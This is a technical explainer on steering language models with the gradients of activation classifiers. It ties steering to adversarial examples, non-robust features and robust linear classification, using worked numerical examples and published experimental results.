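# Adversarial fragility of classifiers whose gradients steer language models

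## What it means to steer a model with a classifier's gradient

Steering with a classifier's gradient changes what a language model writes by editing its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. An engineer first trains a small classifier to recognise a property, such as a friendly tone, from those numbers. The engineer then computes which small change to the numbers would raise the classifier's score fastest, and applies it. This sometimes makes the text friendlier, but sometimes it raises the score without making the text friendlier, because the same calculation is the standard way to fool a classifier.

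### Activations, classifiers and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers before it predicts the next one. After every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the activation in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. An edit to this sum at one layer therefore carries forward into the later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

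An activation classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict a label from a language model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs texts with and without the labeled property through the language model, records the activations at a chosen layer and fits the classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results and a constant. In logistic regression, that sum is the log-odds of the label, so a sum of 0 means a probability of one half.

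The classifier's gradient with respect to the activation gives how much the score would change for a small increase in each number in the activation. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector at every activation, but for a nonlinear classifier it varies with the activation.

Steering a model means changing its activations during a run to change its output. The usual method adds a fixed vector, often the mean difference, which is the average activation of examples with a property minus the average of those without it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) scales its vectors so that one unit moves the average activation without a behaviour exactly onto the average with it, and tests pushes of up to two units in either direction. A classifier's gradient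 can also supply the direction. Plug and Play Language Models (2019) used one to guide open-ended text, and K-Steering (2025) uses the gradient of a nonlinear classifier with several labels.

### The steering step and the attack step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formal definition, a change δ no larger than a budget ε that makes the classifier's top label for x + δ differ from its top label for the original input x. This definition doesn't include the true label, so it relies on ε being too small for the change to alter the right answer.

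Such changes can be very small. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. A single step that changed no pixel value by more than 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, cut its accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8%. They also trained a network on attacked images so that it would learn to resist them, a method called adversarial training. This network scored 73.5% under the same attack, but an attack of many small steps, which could change each pixel value by up to 16, cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

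Their attack can aim at a chosen label. For an image X and a target class, it takes the step

$$X' = X - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where J is the classifier's loss if the target were the correct answer. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, the paper that introduced K-Steering, write the steering step as

$$a' = a - \alpha\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}\big(g(a)\big),$$

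where a is the activation, g the classifier, α the step size, and L a loss that falls as the score of the wanted label rises. Ordinary training holds the example fixed and adjusts the classifier to fit it. Both of these formulas hold the classifier fixed and adjust the example, in whichever direction the classifier counts as more of the target.

The remaining differences in the formulas are minor. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, which gives the largest gain (to a first approximation) when the limit applies to each pixel separately. The steering step keeps the gradient's full values, which works best when the limit applies to the overall length of the change. Both steps can be repeated. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an attack that raises the log-probability of a target class in small increments, and a steering method can do the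 same with activations. Oozeer and colleagues built their steering method by extending an earlier one that used the gradients of probes to adversarially attack a model's activations.

Adversarial attacks and steering have different aims. Someone who attacks an image classifier wants it to label a picture "airplane" while a person still sees a dog. Someone who steers a language model wants a real change in the text it produces. After the steering step, the remaining layers produce text from the altered activation, with no access to the classifier. If the step raises the classifier's score but changes nothing else, the steering has failed, even though the same result would be a complete success for an attacker.

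### A worked example

Consider a linear classifier on activations of 4,096 numbers, with every weight equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. Shift each number by 0.05, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score. None of them cancel, so the total is

$$4096 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 2.05.$$

Now make shifts of the same size with random signs. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is

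$$\sqrt{4096} \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.032,$$

which is 64 times smaller. Suppose the classifier started at log-odds of −1, a probability of 0.27 that the text has the property. The aligned shift takes the log-odds to about 1.05 and the probability to 0.74, so the classifier's verdict flips. A typical random shift moves the probability by less than one percentage point.

The sign step and the plain gradient step are identical here because all the weights have the same size. A steering step with α = 5 and a loss equal to minus the score would produce exactly this shift.

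Sadeghi and Becker found that in Llama 3.1 8B, at a layer a little before the middle, the variance among texts with the same label averages about 0.01 per coordinate. That is a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.05 in each coordinate is half the typical spread. The whole shift, measured along the weight vector, has a length of 3.2. If the coordinates varied independently, the standard deviation in that direction would also be 0.1, and the shift would be 32 standard deviations long. Coordinates in a real model do not vary independently, so the figure of 32 does not describe an actual network. It shows how a change can be modest in every coordinate and still carry the activation off the data manifold, the region that real text produces.

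*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this arithmetic. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, shifting each input by ε in the direction that raises a linear score increases that score by εmn. The increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise has an expected effect of zero. The paper tests this on a logistic classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the shifted digits, and the pattern of shifts has no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

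The calculation doesn't depend on what the label means. The score rises by 2.05 whether the weights pick out the numbers that the language model uses to set its tone or rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in real data but that a small change can reverse.

### Three outcomes of a steering step

We can't distinguish these cases by the score, so we have to look at what the model does next. If its output changes in the way the label describes, the direction is meaningful.

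Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) reported an early example of this result in *Under the Hood*. They trained classifiers to predict, from the activations of an LSTM (a type of language model older than the transformer), whether a sentence's main verb should be singular or plural. Such models often choose the wrong form in long sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb. The researchers paused the model just after the subject, changed its activations with one gradient step that moved the classifiers' prediction toward the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. The share of sentences in which the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% in sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. Its predictions for the other words barely changed. The gain is evidence that the classifiers had found activations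 that the model uses to choose its verbs. It doesn't show that the method can improve grammar unaided, because the researchers supplied the correct answer.

More recent models give similar results in some settings. *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 paper on how language models represent whether an answer is correct, steered Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from 200 questions. This shifted the model's answers to 617 other questions by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering strength. As a control, the paper also tested a random direction, which shifted the answers by 0.8 points the other way, a change indistinguishable from chance.

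Alternatively, the classifier's score rises but the named change never appears in the output, which means the step has followed an exploited direction. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) found both results in *What if This Modified That?*. They gave BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where either "was" or "were" fits, depending on the parse. Their probes predicted grammatical structure from BERT's activations. They used gradient descent on a probe's loss to alter the activations until the probe's output matched one parse or the other, then ran the remaining layers. The model's choice of verb followed the parse when the probe predicted the distance between words in the parse tree. It did not follow consistently when the probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, although that probe also scored well on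 held-out text.

Tucker and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of BERT that other researchers had adapted for answering questions. The probes again detected the intended parse, but the answers hardly changed, and the layer where they inserted the change mattered more than which parse they had chosen. They noted that their procedure closely resembles an adversarial attack, and that a change in the probe's output alone would reveal a mismatch between probe and model. They interpret the question-answering result as showing that the model carried the grammatical information without using it. An exploited direction can therefore arise either because the classifier is flawed or because it correctly detects something that the later layers ignore.

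A direction can count as exploited even when the text changes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction meant to make a model's answers correct more often, one of which uses the gradient of a probe's score. The outputs changed, but none of the methods consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions. The evaluations were small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

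A step can also degrade the output, making the text repetitive, incoherent or wrong about unrelated matters. Oozeer and colleagues saw coherence collapse quickly when they took several large steps. Degradation can accompany either of the other results. For example, a reply may become both friendlier and less coherent. Researchers therefore measure this side effect separately, as the change that a step makes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker compare next-token predictions on neutral sentences with and without the step, and compute the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A value of zero means that the step did not change those predictions. The measure covers only neutral text, as they point out, and two directions with equal side effects may still disrupt a particular task to different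 degrees.

### Why the output has to define "meaningful"

Images allow a quicker check, because a person can look at the altered picture. The theory of adversarial examples uses human perception to define in advance which changes to an image should not matter. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat adversarial training as a contest over a set of allowed changes, in which an inner attack finds the worst change and an outer update adjusts the classifier to withstand it. For images, they choose the set to capture perceptual similarity, so that every allowed change leaves the picture looking much the same.

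Nobody can tell by looking at a list of 4,096 activations whether a shift of 0.05 in each coordinate has left the content unchanged or turned a curt reply into a warm one. There is therefore no agreed budget that separates a harmless change from a substantive one.

Some recent tools translate activations into words, which could help people inspect them, but the output can be false or too vague to check. An activation oracle (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A natural language autoencoder pairs one model that describes an activation in a sentence with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the sentence. According to *From Correlation to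 Cause* (2026), the descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model had read, at a rate that does not fall with further training.

Better accuracy would not remove the difficulty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. The network that writes such sentences is also trained and takes activations as input, so a step that fools a probe might fool it too, particularly if the step produces an activation unlike those from the real text used in training.

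That leaves the model's own behaviour as the test. A direction is meaningful if moving along it changes the output in the way the classifier's label describes. Researchers measure this in several ways. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, increase the strength of a push and measure how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one rises. Their measure uses fixed multiple-choice answers, so it would not detect a loss of fluency in free text. Bajwa and Poesio measured separately whether a push changes how the model perceives a situation and whether it elicits the behaviour, and found that the two measures can disagree outright. "Friendlier output" is therefore an incomplete target until someone specifies which output to examine and how to score it.

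## Why accurate classifiers depend on fragile features

Adversarial examples fool even very accurate classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that much of this vulnerability comes from the data. Researchers had long attributed it to defects in the classifier, such as overfitting, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. According to the paper, ordinary datasets contain many non-robust features that people cannot see, and classifiers learn them because they predict the label well. If this is right, an accurate classifier's gradient may look like noise even when it points along a pattern that correlates with the label.

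### Useful features and robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a faint texture that nobody has a name for. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful (for some ρ > 0) if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

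It is γ-robustly useful (for some γ > 0) if the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker may make to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test, but an attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero.

If two features both have a usefulness of 0.8, but the allowed changes can move one by at most 0.1 and the other by up to 1.5, their worst-case correlations are 0.7 and −0.7, so only the first is robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish them. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature with weight w contributes −w·E[y·f(x)], which depends on the feature only through its usefulness, so both features get the same weight. Adversarial training does distinguish them, because it computes the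 loss after the attacker's change.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers more than it was meant to. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one gives a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only elsewhere. So the definition can't establish that fragile patterns carry information of their own, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

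### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and use the classifier's gradient to change the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

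Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and they limited the length of the whole change to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly, moves each number by 0.009, or a little over 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with wrong labels.

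| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers scored far higher, so the tiny changes must have carried information about real members of the target class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images.

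The fixed-target results are stronger evidence, even though they are lower. With random targets, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its new label. The attack may add a faint trace of the target's visible features, which helps the classifier because no other visible feature competes with it. Goh tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear classifier on the random-target images, using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, so a good part of the 63.3% may come from robust features.

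With fixed targets, each class always maps to the same other class, so every image labelled "frog" might be a photograph of a dog that the attack has altered toward "frog". The visible content predicts the new label perfectly, and a classifier that relies on it will call real dogs frogs. Goh's robust features scored 6.81% here, which is worse than guessing, so they can't explain the classifier's 43.7% on the true labels. When Ilyas and colleagues tested the same classifier against the shifted labels, it scored only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the invisible changes than from the visible animals. As a control, they built the dataset with a robust classifier's gradient. A network trained on that version scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

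This preference for fragile patterns depends on the attack. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, and his new classifier scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. The first score is still well above guessing, but the higher second score shows that this classifier relied more on the visible content than on the fragile patterns.

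### Taking the fragile features out

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building a "robustified" training set that keeps only the features a robust classifier responds to. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust classifier's second-to-last layer. The features that classifier ignores therefore come from the unrelated image and have no connection with the label.

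Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for the original images. Changing only the data had made the classifier much harder to fool. The gain did not come from the rebuilding procedure itself, since a set built in the same way from a non-robust classifier gave 87.7% and 0.8%.

However, the gain is partial and shrinks under stronger attacks. Adversarial training on the original images kept 82.5% accuracy at the same attack length. When Crawford and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0% for a network trained on a robustified set, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that most of the successful attacks on the first network still used features that other networks shared. They attribute this to robust features containing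 fragile ones, which ordinary training picks out again.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that fragile and robust features are entangled. On their account, many fragile features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained classifiers on the fixed-target images, where only fragile features help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust ones should. If the two kinds were unrelated, accuracy should have fallen below chance. Instead, it was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. The CIFAR-10 result is only slightly above chance, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain if fragile features are only artefacts of a dataset.

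### Why attacks transfer between classifiers

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another that the attacker has never seen. Shared fragile features would explain this, since two networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples were most likely to fool the designs that learned most from these images. This result supports the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

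*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) considers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source, each of which classifies most of its own sample correctly and with confidence. It proves that, with high probability, a single direction fools both classifiers on most of their training points. That direction need not be either classifier's gradient. In the paper's simplest example, following one classifier's gradient changes none of the other's predictions.

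Springer and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples made with an ordinary network seldom transferred to networks of other designs, while examples made with a slightly robust network transferred far more often. This suggests that a little robustness shifts a network's gradient toward features that many networks share.

Transfer does not prove that a direction follows a real pattern in the data, though. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe another route. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If an activation h is a sum of feature directions v_i (each of length 1) with strengths a_i, then reading off feature j gives

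$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on real inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. In small artificial networks, the attacks found by gradient descent closely matched those predicted from how the features overlap. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more similar. Overlap is enough to produce adversarial examples in these networks, though it isn't the only possible cause. This matters for steering because language models also pack many features into each activation.

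### Bugs or features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature at all. He changed the attack so that it minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where f is the classifier under attack and the f_i are ten others trained on the same task. The added term keeps the ten others on the correct label y, which discourages any change that they would also respond to. The resulting images still fooled f 98.6% of the time. A freshly trained network gave the target label for only 0.8% of them, against 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran relabelled such images and trained a new classifier on them, it scored below 3% on the true labels.

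He also built a task whose data, he argued, contain no fragile features under any reasonable definition. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large changes to these images. A large network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test image after a shift of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so its weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

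The original team accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they wrote that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing a model's defects will therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's images do not fool other models, and that a classifier trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

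Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected to the relabelling. He trained a network briefly, kept only the training images that it got wrong, and used its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. A trained model's labels therefore carry information about what it has learned, even without any adversarial change. The team replied that this information must consist of features that hold for new images, or the second network would have failed. They also had a counterexample in Nakkiran's images. The labels of those images agree with the original network just as well, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. This answers the objection, because if information carried by the labels were the whole explanation, both sets would train a new network equally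 well.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged the usefulness of fragile features by testing them under different kinds of training. They built datasets that held only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways: to classify labelled images, to match altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, and to remove noise. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the classes from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy that the original images gave. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the fraction was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between network designs but poorly between ways of training. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. The 2019 result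 still stands, since fragile features do predict labels, but the later findings limit where those features are useful. Steering has a similar mismatch, because the probe learns to classify while the language model learned to predict text. The parallel is loose, as the probe works on the language model's own activations.

Fragile cues can cause errors even in ordinary classification. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. On that 4.3%, removing fine detail corrected 31.8% of the standard network's errors. Some of that improvement is a selection effect, because the standard network was wrong on every image in the group and could only improve. In a more informative test, moving the fine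 detail of these images onto others transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the cues misled the network almost only in the images they came from.

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, but how common each one is remains an open question. Crawford and colleagues call an example an "adversarial bug" if it uses no predictive feature of the data. To detect bugs, they train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting point. They measure how far the attack shifts the four networks' average prediction, then divide by the typical difference in that prediction between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack barely changes the other networks' average prediction, while a score of 1 means it shifts that prediction as much as a real change of class typically would.

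For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255. That fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest attacks mostly used quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly used features that all five shared. The method treats anything the networks share as a feature of the data, so it would misclassify a quirk that arises in every training run. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds to form a continuum.

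### Two different failures of a steering gradient

In the image experiments, a fragile feature counts as a weakness because people can't see it. That reason doesn't apply to a language model's activations, which nobody needs to see. If the model's later layers use a fragile pattern to set the tone, a very small push along that pattern could make the text friendlier, and the direction would be meaningful. So a push along a non-robust feature doesn't necessarily just fool the classifier.

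A probe's gradient may follow a real pattern in the training data that does not control the model's output. Suppose that most of the friendly texts used to train a probe came from customer-service chats. Activations that encode "customer service" would then predict friendliness, and any good probe trained on those texts would use them. Moving the activations in that direction would raise the score of every such probe. The text might start to sound like a help desk, or it might not change at all if the later layers do not use that information. The question-answering version of BERT that Tucker and colleagues studied may be an example.

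The gradient may instead follow a quirk of one trained probe, caused by its random starting weights or by noise in its labels. A step along that gradient would not change the output of other probes trained for the same property, and there would be no reason to expect it to change the language model's behavior either.

An engineer can tell these failures apart by training several probes on different samples and checking whether a step that raises one probe's score also raises the others. A step that raises only one score has exploited a quirk of that probe. If the other scores rise too, a quirk is less likely, but the engineer still doesn't know how the step affects the model's output. The relabel-and-retrain experiment would have the same limit if it were repeated with activations instead of images.

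The remedies also differ. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the network's weights shift slightly. At the smallest attack size, it cut the share of examples scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average change needed to alter a shared feature stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Smoother training, earlier stopping or averaging over several probes may likewise remove quirks from a steering gradient. None of them would stop a probe from associating friendliness with customer service, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen that association. Breaking it requires training texts in which one appears without the other, such as curt replies from a help desk and warm letters between friends.

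## Linear classifiers: detecting a property and changing it

Better training texts can stop a probe from confusing friendliness with customer service but do not guarantee a good steering direction. Even with perfect data, the direction that best separates two groups of activations usually differs from the direction that leads from one group to the other. When the groups have a simple shape, algebra gives the exact difference. Recent experiments have measured how much this difference matters in language models.

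### The best classifier for two Gaussian classes

Suppose that activations with a property follow a Gaussian distribution around a mean μ₁, and activations without it follow one around μ₀. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary around their mean in every direction. If the two classes are equally common, the log-odds of the property at an activation x are the difference between the two log-densities. Each log-density contains the term −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), with its own mean for μ. The parts that are quadratic in x are identical, so they cancel and leave

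$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} = \Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - m),$$

where Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference and m is the midpoint between the means. Its gradient is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

On such data, no classifier is more accurate than this linear one, which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. Logistic regression also learns this direction given enough examples.

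When the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, so wᵢ = Δμᵢ/σᵢ². A difference of 0.4 between the class means gives a weight of 0.4 if the coordinate's standard deviation is 1, and a weight of 40 if it is 0.1. This suits detection, because a small shift is strong evidence in a coordinate that otherwise varies little. However, a steering step along w moves activations mostly in the directions where real activations vary least.

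### A two-dimensional example

Take Δμ = (2, 0.4) and Σ = diag(4, 0.01), so that the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of 0.1. Then

$$w = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\ \tfrac{0.4}{0.01}\right) = (0.5,\ 40),$$

and the cosine of its angle with Δμ is 17/(40.0 × 2.04) ≈ 0.21. The angle is about 78 degrees, so the best classifier's gradient is closer to perpendicular to the mean difference than to parallel.

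This classifier is right 98% of the time, while one with Δμ as its weights would be right only 70% of the time. But it is also easy to fool, because a step of 0.21 along w from either mean reaches the decision boundary, even though the means are 2.04 apart. A step of 0.42 from the negative mean gives the activation the average score of the positive class. That step moves the second coordinate by 0.42 and the first by only 0.005, although the class means differ by 2 in the first.

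If the model's later layers set the tone of the text from the first coordinate, this step covers about 0.3% of the required distance, and the text will not change. If they use the second coordinate, the same step will work very well. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so an engineer can't use its accuracy to determine which one applies.

The second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. With both coordinates scaled to unit variance, its correlation with the label is 0.89, against 0.45 for the first. A change of length 0.25 to the unscaled input can lower the second correlation to −0.22, but the first only to 0.34.

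Adding a constant λ to every variance before dividing weakens the effect. The direction becomes

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where I is the identity matrix. If λ equals the average variance, 2.005, then w_λ is proportional to (0.33, 0.20), and its angle with Δμ falls to about 19 degrees. The step to the boundary grows from 0.21 to 0.96, while accuracy falls from 98% to 71%. As λ increases further, the direction approaches Δμ.

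### Weights that extract a signal and the pattern it leaves

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings ran into the same problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warned that a surgeon who used a classifier's largest weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the brain signal, but its weight is as large as the first's because the classifier needs it to cancel the distractor.

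In a second example, the means of two Gaussian classes differ only in the first channel. The second channel alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the label. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the second channel. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

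Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which is how the signal appears in the data. To turn a filter w into its pattern, they multiply it by the covariance of the data and divide by the variance of the classifier's score. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies this rule to find which areas of the cortex contributed to speech decoders.

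For the Gaussian classes above, the conversion gives back the mean difference. If a fraction π of the examples have the property, the covariance of all the data together is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by w gives

$$\big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

If the two classes in the two-dimensional example are equally common, the scaling factor is 1 + 17/4 = 5.25, so the filter (0.5, 40) becomes 5.25 × (2, 0.4).

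Steering writes a property into an activation, which is a reason to steer along the pattern, but not a decisive one. Later layers have to read the property out, and they may cancel noise as a good classifier does. In the heartbeat example, a layer that computes the first channel minus the second responds 1.4 times as strongly to a push along (1, −1) as to an equally long push along (1, 0). Only an experiment on a real model can show which direction its later layers respond to more strongly.

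### What robust training does to a linear classifier

Adversarial training moves a linear classifier's gradient toward the mean difference. Write the classifier's score as wᵀx + b and the label as y = ±1, so that the margin y(wᵀx + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who may add any change δ of length at most ε lowers the margin most by moving directly against the gradient, which gives

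$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big) = y\big(w^\top x+b\big) - \varepsilon\|w\|.$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖ subtracted from every margin. If ε limits the change to each coordinate separately, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) calculates a linear classifier's error under this per-coordinate limit when the classes are Gaussian, and proves that no nonlinear classifier can do better than the best linear one.

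The best robust classifier is also the best ordinary classifier for an altered problem. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) considers classes with means μ and −μ and proves that the robust optimum has weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Here z is the allowed shift that brings the two classes closest together, measured relative to their spread. For a limit on length, z satisfies Σ⁻¹(μ − z) = cz for some positive number c, and solving for the weights gives

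$$w \propto \big(\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{c}I\big)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the family w_λ with λ = 1/c. As the attack budget grows from zero to half the distance between the means, λ grows from zero to infinity, and the gradient's direction changes from Σ⁻¹Δμ to Δμ. This correspondence is an inference from the algebra and holds exactly only for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Nobody has shown that it carries over to probes of real activations.

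In the two-dimensional example, the family trades accuracy on unaltered data for accuracy under attack:

| Direction | Angle from Δμ | Step from a class mean to the boundary | Accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (best classifier) | 78° | 0.21 | 98% | 55% |
| λ = 0.24 (most robust at this length) | 62° | 0.47 | 80% | 68% |
| λ = 2.005 (average variance) | 19° | 0.96 | 71% | 67% |
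| Δμ | 0° | 1.02 | 70% | 66% |

Training against attacks of length 0.2 rotates the gradient by only 16 degrees, although such attacks make the ordinary classifier nearly useless. Reaching λ = 2.005 would require training against attacks of length about 0.39.

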